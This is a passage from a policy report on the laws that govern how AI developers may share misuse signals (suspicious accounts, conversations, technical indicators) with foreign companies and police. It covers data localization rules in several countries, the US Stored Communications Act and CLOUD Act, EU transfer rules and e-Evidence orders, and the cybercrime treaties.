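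Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police might have found too little to act on, or they might have had other information that made the conversations look more alarming. OpenAI had only the account, so it could not compare the conversations with what police knew.

None of the remedies for the Australian delays would clearly have helped here. In June 2025 there was no incident to report because nobody had yet been hurt, so a deadline for reporting incidents would not have applied. A contact point makes it easier to call the police but doesn't help a company decide whether to call. As in Australia, the company held back the warning because of its own judgement, not a data localization rule, although privacy law and its emergency exceptions affect what a developer may hand over.

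The advice to share early, even with partial information, is also harder to apply to a misuse signal than to a security incident. If OpenAI had told Services Australia in August about a break-in that later proved harmless, the agency would have wasted a few days of its technicians' time. If a developer reports a user who was writing a crime novel, armed police may arrive at an innocent person's home, and a later correction won't undo that. A lower reporting threshold will flag more dangerous people but also more innocent people, and OpenAI gave no figures on either with its promise to Canada.

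Banks face a similar choice, but less is at stake in each report. A bank can file a suspicious transaction report without showing that harm is imminent, and a financial intelligence unit (FIU) can compare it with other reports before the police see it. In June 2025, OpenAI's staff had no such body to report to, so they could only call the police or keep the matter to themselves.

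## What do data localization rules forbid?

Even if a developer decides to warn someone abroad, the law may restrict the warning. How much it does depends on which country's law applies, what the signal contains and who receives it.

| Law | Must data stay in the country? | May a copy leave? | May a company give data to foreign authorities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: two 2021 laws and the 2024 transfer rules | Yes, for operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle a lot of personal data | Yes, on conditions that depend on amount and sensitivity | Not without official approval |
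| Russia: personal data law | Yes, for Russian citizens' data | Yes, after notifying the regulator | No separate ban, but the regulator can stop a transfer |
| India: central bank's payment data rule | Yes | Mostly not | Only with the central bank's approval |
| India: 2025 data protection rules | Only data that the government designates | Yes, unless the government restricts it | On any conditions the government sets |
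| Vietnam: cybersecurity and data laws | Yes for Vietnamese companies; for foreign ones, if ordered | Yes, with an impact assessment | No separate ban, but the government can stop a transfer |
| EU: GDPR | No | Yes, on conditions | A foreign order is not enough by itself |
| US: 2025 rule on bulk sensitive data | No | Yes, except in certain commercial deals involving six countries | No separate rule |

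### China

China has all three kinds of obstacle: a localization rule, transfer restrictions and a blocking rule. Article 40 of its privacy law requires operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that handle more than a set amount of personal information, to store in China the personal information they collect there (English translation in China Justice Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of China*, 2021). To send any of it abroad, they normally have to pass a security assessment by the national cyberspace regulator. Under Article 38, other companies can instead get a certificate or sign the regulator's standard contract with the recipient. The rules for the certificate, the newest option, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *China's Data Outbound Rules Update* (2025).

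In March 2024, China's regulator exempted many smaller transfers through its *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (translated by Hao, 2024). The requirements a company must meet now depend mainly on how many people's information it has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

| Sent abroad so far this year | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information on up to 100,000 people | None of the three |
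| Ordinary information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on up to 10,000 | A standard contract or a certificate |
| Ordinary information on 1 million people or more, sensitive information on 10,000 or more, or any "important data" | A security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment whatever the number. Other companies don't have to treat data as "important" unless the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that it is.

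An email address is ordinary personal information, so the Chinese developer in the invented case could probably send the ring's address to the US developer without any of the three. The law lists financial accounts as sensitive, so sending even one bank account number would require a standard contract or a certificate. The count covers everything the company sends abroad, so a developer that routinely exports its users' data may have used up its allowance before it finds a fraud.

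If the ring signed up from outside China, another exemption may apply. Companies may send personal information back out of China without using any of the three mechanisms if it came from abroad for processing and they have added no domestic personal information or important data. The drafters seem to have had outsourced data processing in mind, so it isn't certain that data from a foreign user's chatbot account qualifies.

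Even where these exemptions apply, Article 39 requires a company that sends personal information abroad to identify the recipient to the person the information is about and obtain that person's separate consent. A fraudster is unlikely to agree, and asking would reveal the investigation. The law waives consent in some situations, including emergencies that threaten life or property.

China's blocking rule is stricter. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in the Cyber Policy Portal translation, bars organisations and individuals in China from providing data stored there to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without official approval. Article 41 of the privacy law repeats the ban. A violation can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). When the Data Security Law was new, Gibson Dunn (2021) pointed out that it doesn't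 name the authority that gives approval.

Article 36 covers all data, personal or not. The Chinese developer would therefore need approval to send the domain name of the bogus trading site to the police in Munich, but could send it to a German bank without approval. The bank might then inform the police itself, but if the developer had arranged this in advance, a Chinese official could reasonably see it as a way around the ban.

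### Russia, India and Vietnam

Since 2015, companies that collect Russian citizens' personal data have had to record and store it in databases in Russia. A 2025 amendment explicitly forbids them to use foreign databases for this initial recording and storage. They may send a copy abroad afterwards, once they have notified the regulator, Roskomnadzor, which can prohibit the transfer. Russia has enforced the storage rule against foreign companies, including LinkedIn, which it blocked in 2016.

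In July 2026 Russia also changed how it judges whether a foreign country is safe for personal data. According to *Россия ввела "практический тест" на передачу данных пользователей за рубеж* (2026), an article in the government newspaper Российская газета, officials will look at how well a country protects data in practice and no longer rely on the treaties it has joined. This leaves companies less sure in advance which countries will pass.

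India's strictest rule covers only payments. In 2018 its central bank ordered payment companies to store their full transaction data only in India. If they process a payment abroad, they must delete the foreign copy within a day, although data on the foreign part of an international payment may also be kept abroad. They need the central bank's approval to share data with a foreign regulator. The rule doesn't apply to an AI developer's chat records. But if the fraud ring had Indian victims, the developer would hold the ring's messages, while the matching payment records would be stored in India under much tighter control.

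India's general data protection rules, published in November 2025, are looser. They allow transfers abroad unless the government restricts them, and the government may set conditions on making data available to foreign states or bodies those states control. It may also require companies it selects, based on the volume or sensitivity of their data, to keep specified kinds of data in India. These provisions are scheduled to take effect in May 2027. Their impact on AI developers will depend on which companies and data the government chooses.

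A 2022 Vietnamese decree requires domestic companies to store users' data in the country. Foreign companies in certain online businesses have to do so only if the Ministry of Public Security orders it, after someone has used their service to break the law and they have failed to cooperate. Vietnam has since replaced the cybersecurity law on which the decree is based, so the details may change. Under a separate personal data law, in force since January 2026, a company that sends personal data abroad must file an impact assessment with the authorities within 60 days of the first transfer, so it does not have to file before sending an urgent warning. A third law adds conditions for data that the government classes as "important" or "core".

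### The EU and the US

The GDPR does not generally require data to be stored in the EU. Chapter V lets personal data leave if the European Commission has found that the destination protects data adequately, as it has for Japan, or if the sender provides safeguards such as the Commission's standard contract terms. It also allows exceptions for particular situations. Police forces follow a separate EU directive with similar conditions.

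Under Article 48, the GDPR's blocking rule, EU countries may recognise or enforce a foreign court or authority's order to hand over personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. This is weaker than China's rule because it covers only personal data, and a company may still send the data if it has another lawful ground under Chapter V.

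The US rule has a different purpose. The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), an official set of questions and answers, describes it as a response to foreign adversaries that use commercial deals to obtain Americans' data. Most of the rule took effect on 8 April 2025. The six "countries of concern" are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The restrictions also apply to companies based in those countries and to most people who live there.

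The Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025) applies only to large amounts of data and to four kinds of arrangement: the sale or licensing of data, and contracts with suppliers, employees or investors. Its thresholds cover a 12-month period and range from the genomes of more than 100 Americans to linked identifiers, such as names combined with network addresses, for more than 100,000. For health or financial data, the threshold is more than 10,000 people. Removing names or encrypting the data doesn't exempt it. In one of the rule's examples, an American researcher shares bulk biological data with a colleague in a country of concern for a joint paper, with no payment on either side, and the rule doesn't apply.

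A US developer that sent the Chinese developer one suspicious email address, free of charge, would therefore not come close to breaking the rule, but a permanent exchange might. In another example, a US organisation charges an annual fee for access to a database of bulk personal data, and giving access to a member from a country of concern would be a prohibited sale. An exchange for AI misuse as large as the Lantern programme could plausibly hold data on more than 100,000 Americans. If it charged membership fees and admitted a Chinese developer, it would need legal advice first. The rule exempts fraud and money-laundering information that US banks voluntarily share with banks in countries of concern.

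The restriction also applies in only one direction. The Department of Justice confirms that the rule does not restrict US companies from receiving data from China.

### From a description of a method to a conversation

A description of how a scam works normally contains no personal data. China's privacy law, like the GDPR, covers information about an identified or identifiable person, and the US rule covers sensitive data about Americans. None of them stops the US developer from telling people in any country that fraudsters are using chatbots to write fake job offers. Most file hashes can be shared for the same reason.

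One exception is China's blocking rule, which still applies if the recipient is a foreign police force. China also restricts sharing descriptions of software flaws, for reasons unrelated to privacy. Clifford Chance notes that, under rules from July 2021, a company that finds a flaw in its network product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. The same rules forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A description can also become personal data if it is too detailed. If the US developer illustrated the scam with a retired dentist from a named Bavarian village, the neighbours could probably work out who it was.

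IP addresses are harder to classify. In 2016, the EU's highest court held that an IP address is personal data if the organisation holding it has legal means it could reasonably use to identify the user, for instance with the internet provider's help. A home user's address will often qualify, while a rented server's address may identify only a hosting company. The US rule counts an IP address as an identifier but doesn't cover a list of addresses with nothing else linked to them.

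The context that makes an indicator useful can also bring it under the law. In one of the US rule's examples, a company sells a plain list of device numbers to a buyer who asked for devices that had connected to the wireless network of a restaurant in a particular government building. The list becomes sensitive because the request reveals where the devices were.

An account record that identifies a person is personal data almost everywhere, even if the account uses a false name. It may contain an email address, login IP addresses and payment details. The law that applies depends partly on where the user lives and where the company operates. Russia's storage rule protects Russian citizens, for example, and the US rule's thresholds count only Americans. The GDPR applies to a US developer's European subsidiary and can reach a US company that offers services to people in the EU, but it may not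 cover the account of a fraud ring that signed up from Cambodia.

A conversation may also contain data about other people, such as the ring's German victims. In China, financial account details in a chat would be sensitive information. The American thresholds will rarely matter for a single conversation, but they could for a large archive. If a collection combines several types of data, the lowest threshold applies, so identifiers linked to victims' bank details would count as bulk data at 10,000 Americans instead of 100,000. A US law from 1986 may restrict the US developer more, since it generally forbids certain online services from disclosing the contents of users' communications. Lawyers disagree on whether it covers chatbots.

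The content of a signal and its recipient both matter in the invented case.

| Sender and recipient | Signal | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| US developer to Chinese developer | The ring's email address | The US bulk data rule does not apply to one free disclosure; other privacy law may |
| Chinese developer to US developer | The same email address | Probably no assessment or contract, but notice and consent unless an exception applies |
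| Chinese developer to a German bank | The website's domain name | Probably none |
| Chinese developer to the Munich police | The same domain name | Official approval |
| Munich police to US developer | A victim's complaint | The EU's conditions for transfers by police |

### Storage regions and staff abroad

AI developers also keep data in particular countries by choice. OpenAI began offering some business customers storage in Europe in February 2025 and later added other regions. These commitments are contract terms, so the developer and customer can change them. They usually cover the customer's stored content, but not necessarily every security log or the computers that run the model. A bank in Frankfurt may want such a commitment to satisfy its lawyers, even though the GDPR doesn't require it.

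Local storage, whether required by contract or by law, doesn't determine who may view the data. An investigator in San Francisco can open a conversation stored on a Frankfurt server without anyone moving the file. Under the GDPR, this still counts as a transfer if the investigator works for a separate company, such as the US parent of a European subsidiary. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data was adequately protected there. That data was supposed to be stored outside China.

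China's regulator treats remote viewing from abroad as an export. Under the US rule, "access" includes the ability to read or view data, regardless of any security measures. If a US company gives an employee living in China access to bulk financial records, the employment contract becomes a restricted transaction, allowed only if the company meets federal security requirements.

Staff abroad are often allowed to view locally stored records, but only if the company meets the same conditions that apply to sending them a copy. A developer that investigates abuse from one central office needs to meet those conditions before it finds a suspicious account.

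### What localization does to fraud controls

Banks have dealt with this problem for longer. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, found in its *Recommendations to Promote Alignment and Interoperability Across Data Frameworks* (2024) that rules requiring local storage or processing can keep an international bank from combining its own records. Staff then have more trouble recognising fraud across borders, checking for sanctioned customers and managing company-wide risk. They also can't monitor attacks from one place using all the relevant data, and duplicate systems in several countries create more opportunities for error.

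An AI developer could have the same difficulty within its own organisation. If strict rules kept its German and Indian records apart, one team might see a few odd messages in Germany and another a few in India, and neither would recognise that they came from one coordinated group. A rule that requires only a local copy does much less damage, because the company can still analyse a second copy elsewhere.

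The FSB does not measure how much fraud goes undetected as a result, but cites a discussion paper on the subject by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank that gets funding from companies. Its cost figures are firmer. They come from a business survey by the OECD and WTO, which found that localization could raise the cost of managing data by 15% to 55%, depending on the type of measure. Companies that dislike these rules have an interest in reporting high costs, though we would expect localization to raise costs to some extent.

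Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures*, estimated that halving the number of network addresses a defender can see would more than double the likely time to detect a new cyberattack. The team included a senior data scientist at CrowdStrike, which sells this kind of monitoring. The estimate comes from a model, not from observing companies before and after a localization law. Such a law might not remove half of a defender's data, especially if it allows transfers on conditions.

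Time matters more now that AI can find and exploit software flaws. Swire's May 2026 article for the Cross-Border Data Forum, *AI Such as Mythos Preview Raises the Urgency of Cross-Border Flows*, cites industry figures on how quickly flaws are exploited. The average time from a flaw's discovery to its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23.2 days in 2025 and about 20 hours in 2026. A review that takes weeks is of little use against such an attack. Swire wants countries to share security data among "aligned defenders", presumably not with adversaries. That would help the US developer warn Germany, but leave the Chinese developer out.

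The FSB proposes keeping the aims of localization while reducing its side effects. It recommends that governments give payment companies a clear legal way to send data abroad for fraud prevention, allow alternatives to local computing facilities, and estimate the effects of a new restriction before imposing it. Many who commented on the draft also wanted social media and telecoms firms included in the exchange of fraud data, and their argument seems to apply equally to AI developers.

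These recommendations are not binding. In its 2025 progress report, the Financial Stability Board treats the main policy work as finished, leaving implementation to individual countries. A new forum, set up with FATF and the OECD among others, is meant to help countries find and resolve conflicts between their data rules. Mondo Visione reported that an official from the Bank of Italy would chair it.

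### The case for localization

One serious reason for these laws is fear of foreign surveillance. The EU's highest court struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the US, in 2015 and 2020, partly because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Chatbot conversations can reveal illnesses, business plans or political opinions, so a foreign intelligence agency could learn a great deal from them. The US, long a critic of localization, adopted its own bulk data rule because of a similar worry about China.

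But local storage alone gives limited protection. Under a 2018 US law, American authorities can require a US company to produce data it controls even if the server is abroad, such as a German user's chatbot conversations stored in Frankfurt. Blocking rules address this more directly by restricting what the company may hand over. They can also protect people from persecution. If a foreign government demanded a European company's records of an exiled critic's conversations, Article 48 would give the company a legal reason to refuse. BSR's warning about arbitrary arrests in connection with Lantern shows why such protection matters for misuse signals too.

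Some governments also require local storage so that their own police can get data quickly. If a chatbot user in India threatens someone in India, Indian police may not want to ask an American court for the records and wait months. The FSB accepts that some governments require local storage because they doubt they would otherwise get access. It recommends that they first give companies a chance to provide prompt access from wherever the data is. This would avoid duplicate data centres, but a government would have to trust the company, and the foreign government with authority over it, to keep providing access during a dispute. In a country that jails people for their opinions, local storage may put users in more danger by giving police easier access to their data.

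Some governments want their own law to govern their residents' data. *Data Sovereignty* (Balcázar, Ferracane and Weymouth, 2026) argues that international agreement is difficult because governments pursue this aim in different ways. Some keep the data or the equipment under domestic control, while others let data leave if the recipient or its country meets domestic standards. A deal on AI misuse signals that improved privacy protection in the receiving country might therefore satisfy the EU, but it would do little for a government that wants the servers within reach of its own police.

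## Which legal routes can carry a signal abroad?

Laws that restrict disclosure also contain exceptions, and treaties add others. The US developer in the invented case needs one of these exceptions, or legal gateways, before it writes to Munich, and the ones for banks don't cover it.

| Route | Sender and recipient | Data | Main conditions | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Developer to a company or a foreign authority | From the US, account records but rarely conversations | An exception in the sender's own law | Same day, if the developer chooses |
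| Emergency disclosure | Developer to an authority, often at home, which passes it on | Account records and conversations | Danger of death or serious injury | Under an hour to a day |
| Direct order under an agreement | Developer to a foreign police force, prosecutor or court | Whatever the order names | An agreement between the governments and a specific account | Days or weeks |
| Mutual legal assistance | One government to another | Any evidence a domestic court could obtain | A formal request that meets both countries' laws | Many months |

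The police can use an order or a formal request only if they already know which account they want. The German police in the invented case don't know that the ring uses AI, so they will learn of the account only if the developer volunteers the information.

### What a US developer may volunteer

The main American restriction is the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that limits what online services may disclose. It restricts the contents of communications much more strictly than customer records, such as email addresses, login times and payment methods.

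Under the US Code, published on the government's govinfo site, a company may give customer records to "any person other than a governmental entity". The Code defines a "governmental entity" as a federal, state or local body in the US. The Munich police don't fit that definition, so the developer may send them the ring's email address without a court order, although police in San Francisco would normally need a subpoena to get it.

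Contents are harder to share, and the term covers any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message. If the developer writes that an account holder is defrauding German pensioners, it has arguably disclosed contents, but an email address alone gives the police no reason to act. A cautious lawyer might settle for a statement that the developer closed the account for breaking its rules on fraud. That statement would still leave out the victims' names, which the police need most urgently and which appear only in the conversations.

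The Act lets a company disclose contents in some cases, including with consent. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that technology companies usually try to obtain consent through their privacy policies, though lawyers often question whether that is enough. A company may also disclose contents to protect its own rights or property, an exception that fits an attack on the developer's model much better than a fraud against somebody else. A third exception, in the text reproduced by the legal database FindLaw, lets a company give a law enforcement agency material that appears to relate to a crime, but only if the company came across it inadvertently. That is difficult to argue if the company runs a system to look for abuse.

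### Emergencies

A company may disclose contents to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Messages suggesting that scammers are holding workers captive might meet this test, but lost savings don't.

The Act's definition limits this exception to American authorities. A 2006 amendment removed the words "Federal, State, or local" from the exception, but this did not extend it to foreign police because the same law added the definition. A US developer that learns of a planned attack in Munich can therefore send the account records directly to authorities there, but on a literal reading it should send the conversations to an American agency such as the FBI and ask it to pass them on.

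This indirect route can be quick. After the *Charlie Hebdo* attack in Paris in January 2015, French authorities asked the FBI for two suspects' emails. Microsoft later said it had handed them over within 45 minutes of the FBI's request. That worked because the FBI knew whom to call and the emergency was obvious. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether there was an emergency. De Mello Barreto points out that the law lets AI developers pass on such threats but doesn't clearly oblige them to.

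### Does the Act cover chatbots?

All this assumes that the Stored Communications Act applies to conversations with AI systems. Congress wrote it for services that let people send or receive electronic communications and for services that store or process data for the public. A chatbot seems to do both, but the other party to the conversation is the company's own machine.

Most lawyers who have written about this think the Act applies. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes a single warrant rule for all user content. Pell and Salgado also conclude from legislative history that a prompt counts as the contents of a communication even if no second person receives it. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) adds that US courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as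 electronic communications for over 20 years, even though the recipient there is also a computer. A panel summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots probably fall into both of the Act's categories.

The US government seems to share this view, since an agent cited the Act when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT records. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an older application for emails. OpenAI gives user content to police only in response to a warrant or its equivalent.

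According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*, the Act doesn't restrict the government when it obtains records from a participant in the exchange. If the developer is the one answering the user, its copy of the conversation might be such a record.

The other argument depends on how developers may use conversations, because the Act protects stored data only if the company is not authorised to use the contents for anything except storage or processing. In a 2024 ruling, a California appeal court held that Meta and Snap fall outside the Act because they can access and use customers' information for their own business. The digital rights group EFF and two other organisations urged the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision. Under the appeal court's reasoning, a developer that trains models on its users' conversations might be free to share them, while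 conversations under a business contract that forbids training would stay protected.

Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision that squarely settles the question. OpenAI has since cited the Act in lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, asking a federal judge in California to keep the suspect's conversations sealed. Lee's *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (2026) reports that the judge ruled against OpenAI. But unsealing records in a lawsuit is different from volunteering them to foreign police, so the ruling may not help a developer that wants to send a warning.

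Until a higher court decides, a careful developer will act as if the Stored Communications Act applies, because wrongly assuming it doesn't could lead to lawsuits from users. The answer will also matter outside the US, because the Act's two categories of service shape international agreements on access to data, as *The Stored Communications Act at 40* (Pervaiz, 2026) notes.

### Orders under the CLOUD Act

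The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities reach data that US companies store abroad, and it also created a way for foreign authorities to order data directly from those companies. Before that, a British detective with a valid British court order for a suspect's emails could be refused, because US law forbade the company to comply.

The CLOUD Act lets a company hand over conversations as well as records in response to a foreign government's order, if that government has signed an executive agreement with the US and the attorney general has certified to Congress that the agreement meets conditions on privacy and civil liberties. Each order must concern serious crime, name a specific person, account or device, and rest on credible facts. It may not target Americans or anyone in the US. The Act only removes the American prohibition on disclosure. The law of the country that issued the order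 determines whether the company has to obey.

The UK's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 but had not concluded it by mid-2025. If the hypothetical ring's victims were in Manchester instead of Munich, and British police had somehow learned of the ChatGPT-style account, the police could order the provider directly to hand over the conversations.

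These agreements also let developers challenge some American warrants. If a warrant would make a developer break the partner country's law, and the user is neither American nor living in the US, the developer has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change the warrant.

### Mutual legal assistance

Without an agreement, German police who want the conversations have to use mutual legal assistance. A prosecutor sends a request through Germany's justice authorities to the US Department of Justice. American lawyers check it, often ask for more facts, and apply to a US judge for a warrant. The judge needs probable cause that the account contains evidence of a crime, a standard that may be unfamiliar to foreign prosecutors. The developer then gives the material to the American authorities, who send it to Germany.

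A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that requests to the US took about 10 months on average. The developer might delete the conversations before then, so German police can ask American authorities to have them preserved. US law then requires the company to keep them for 90 days, or 180 if the authorities renew the request, which is still less than the 10-month average.

The delay gives two governments and a judge time to examine the request before anyone reads a user's messages. Ten months may be tolerable for evidence at a trial, but it is too long for warning a pensioner who is about to make another payment.

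### Two tests for European data

Suppose the ring also opened an account with a French developer, which wants to send the ring's email address to the US developer. Under the GDPR, the French developer needs a lawful ground for sharing the address at all, and another for sending it outside the EU.

The most likely legal ground for sharing is legitimate interests, under Article 6 of the GDPR. The company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the person concerned don't override it. The GDPR's preamble lists preventing fraud and protecting network security as legitimate interests. An email address linked to a well-documented scam would probably meet this test, but a full conversation probably wouldn't, because the US developer can search for the account without reading about the victims' savings.

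The legal basis for sharing with the police is weaker. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court held that a commercial company cannot, in principle, claim the prosecution of crime as its own legitimate interest, though a legal duty to report would be a valid ground for sharing. The GDPR's preamble accepts that a company may report possible crimes to a competent authority in individual cases. A developer can reasonably rely on that for an occasional report, but probably not for a daily feed of suspicious accounts.

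The French company can send the address to the US under the Commission's standard contract terms, or under an adequacy decision if one covers the recipient. If it has neither, it must rely on the exceptions in Article 49.

| Article 49 exception | Test | Why it fits misuse signals badly |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | The transfer is necessary for an important public interest recognised in EU or national law | Another country's interest in catching the ring is not enough by itself |
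| Legal claims | The transfer is necessary to bring or defend a legal claim | There may be no claim yet, only a suspicion |
| Vital interests | The transfer is necessary to protect someone's life or health, and the person the data describes is incapable of consenting | A suspect who would refuse is still capable of consenting |
| Compelling legitimate interests | No other ground is available, the transfer is not repetitive, and it concerns few people | The company must also inform the regulator and the person concerned |

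The European Data Protection Board reads these exceptions narrowly so that they don't become the rule. They might cover one urgent warning, but similar warnings sent every week are routine, and the last exception explicitly excludes repeated transfers. The vital-interests exception is hard to apply even to a murder threat.

Developers that expect to exchange signals regularly should therefore sign the standard terms in advance. A foreign police force is unlikely to sign them, so the French company's safest course is usually to tell the French police, who can contact their foreign colleagues under the rules for police cooperation.

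### Faster orders in Europe

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets a prosecutor or judge in one member state order data directly from an online service's representative in another. The service has 10 days to comply, or 8 hours in an emergency. The older procedure between EU authorities allows up to 120 days. Services from outside the EU that do business there must also appoint a representative, and the rules apply wherever the data is stored.

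Prosecutors can order basic subscriber details for any crime. For conversations, they need a judge's approval, and in most cases the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Fraud in Germany qualifies because its maximum is five years. The authorities where the representative is based also receive notice of many of these orders and can object, for example to protect press freedom.

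The regulation may not cover every chatbot. It applies to services that let users communicate with each other, and to those that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. A chatbot that keeps years of conversations may qualify, but one that deletes everything at the end of a session may not.

The regulation also can't override American law. If a German judge orders the US developer's Irish representative to produce the ring's conversations, the developer may face a European fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover for refusing, and liability in the US for complying. The developer can object that the order conflicts with foreign law, and a German court would then decide whether to uphold the order. An agreement between the EU and the US would resolve the conflict. Congress gave this kind of conflict as a reason for allowing executive agreements, in findings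 published by govinfo.

### Two cybercrime treaties

The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is the main treaty in this area. Its members include the US, Japan and Germany but not China or Russia. Article 26 lets a government send information to another government without being asked and attach conditions to its use, much like a spontaneous disclosure between FIUs. Members also maintain 24-hour contact points that can request quick preservation of data.

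The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, open for signature since May 2022, would let police in one member country order subscriber information directly from a company in another. If the company didn't answer within 30 days, the police could go through the company's government. To get the content of conversations in an emergency, governments could use the protocol's faster process for helping each other. Serbia and Japan were the first to ratify the protocol, in 2023, but by mid-2025 it still didn't have the five ratifications it needs to take effect.

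The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually reach much further. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. China, Russia, the UK and the EU signed there, but the US did not. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, which will probably take years. It would give countries outside the Budapest Convention a common procedure for requesting electronic evidence and a network of contact points. A German prosecutor could use it to ask China for the bogus trading site's code, though a Chinese authority would still decide whether to provide it.

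Human rights groups and many technology companies object mainly to the treaty's scope. Governments could request evidence on any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if no computer was involved. Some countries punish same-sex relationships or criticism of the government that severely, and they could seek a chatbot user's confessions as evidence. Critics also complain that the treaty leaves most safeguards to each country's own law and could expose security researchers to prosecution.

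The treaty's supporters point to an article ruling out any interpretation that permits the suppression of human rights. A country may also refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe the real purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or sex. But it is free to cooperate anyway, so the protection depends heavily on which government receives the request. Germany would presumably refuse to help prosecute a dissident, but one authoritarian government might help another do so.

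### Between companies

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is closer to what AI developers need than any of these treaties. It lets companies share indicators of cyber threats with one another or with the federal government, even where other laws would forbid it. It also protects them from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that the act limits how the government can disclose shared information or use it for regulation. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat.

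The protection covers threats to computers and networks. If the ring used the US developer's model to write malware, the developer could share the file's hash and identify the server it contacts. A fake investment pitch deceives the victim without attacking their computer, so the protection probably doesn't cover it. Foreign companies can take part, but the definition of a private company excludes foreign governments and bodies they control. The American immunity doesn't protect anyone from a lawsuit in Germany.

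Companies also can't count on the Act lasting. It expired in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods, with several gaps. As of 8 December 2026, it was due to lapse again on 11 December, though a House spending bill included another extension (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has refused to allow a long renewal without a ban on government pressure over online speech. Democrats take over the Senate in January, which may end the deadlock.

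The interruptions seem to have done less damage than one might expect. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange such warnings, told Roll Call there had not been "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but wants Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks.

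Ordinary competition law applies to signals outside the Act, and it does not prohibit warnings between competitors. In 2014 the US antitrust authorities stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies risk breaking the law when they exchange prices or business plans, or agree on how to treat a customer. If all the large developers agreed to refuse any customer that one of them had banned, a single mistake could shut an innocent business out of the market, and a court might well find an illegal boycott. It is much safer for each company to investigate the signals it receives and decide alone how to respond.

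Signals about distillation need particular care because the suspect is often a competitor. EU competition law has similar limits but no equivalent of the 2015 Act's exemption, so companies have to assess for themselves whether their arrangements comply.

### Routes by signal and place of origin

The table below assumes a single signal sent free of charge, and that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots.

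| Signal | Leaving the US | Leaving the EU | Leaving China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a method | Open | Open | Open to companies; foreign police only with official approval |
| Technical indicator | Mostly open; the 2015 Act protects sharing between companies if it concerns a cyber threat | Open if it identifies nobody; otherwise as for an account identifier | Mostly open to companies, except details of unpublished software flaws; foreign police only with official approval |
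| Account identifier | Voluntary disclosure to foreign companies or police | To companies, legitimate interests plus standard terms or an adequacy decision; to foreign police, usually through police at home | To companies, notice and consent unless an exception applies; to foreign police, official approval |
| Conversation | A narrow exception, an emergency disclosure through US authorities, a CLOUD Act order, or mutual legal assistance | To companies, rarely justified; to foreign police, usually mutual legal assistance | To companies, consent and often a standard contract or certificate; to foreign police, official approval, normally through mutual legal assistance |

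## Can a match be found without moving the records?

All of these legal routes depend on the sender knowing whom to contact. In the invented case, the US developer doesn't know that the Chinese developer has an account under the same email address. It could ask every developer in the world about the address, but most would then learn about a suspect they have never dealt with. The legal exceptions also get harder to use as disclosures multiply.

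Some privacy-enhancing technologies let two organisations find out whether they hold the same record without showing each other their other records. The two developers would learn that they share a suspect, then use a legal gateway to exchange information about that one account.

European tax and financial investigators already look for matches without moving the records. *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations* (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021), a legal study, describes one network that does this.

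The AI case is harder in one respect, because the Chinese developer has no firm reason to suspect the ring. Comparing two lists of suspects would therefore find nothing. The US developer would have to compare its list with all the Chinese developer's accounts, nearly all of which belong to innocent people.

### Why hashing alone is weak

The simplest idea is for both developers to hash the email addresses in their records and compare the hashes. The same address always produces the same hash, and nobody can calculate the address from its hash.

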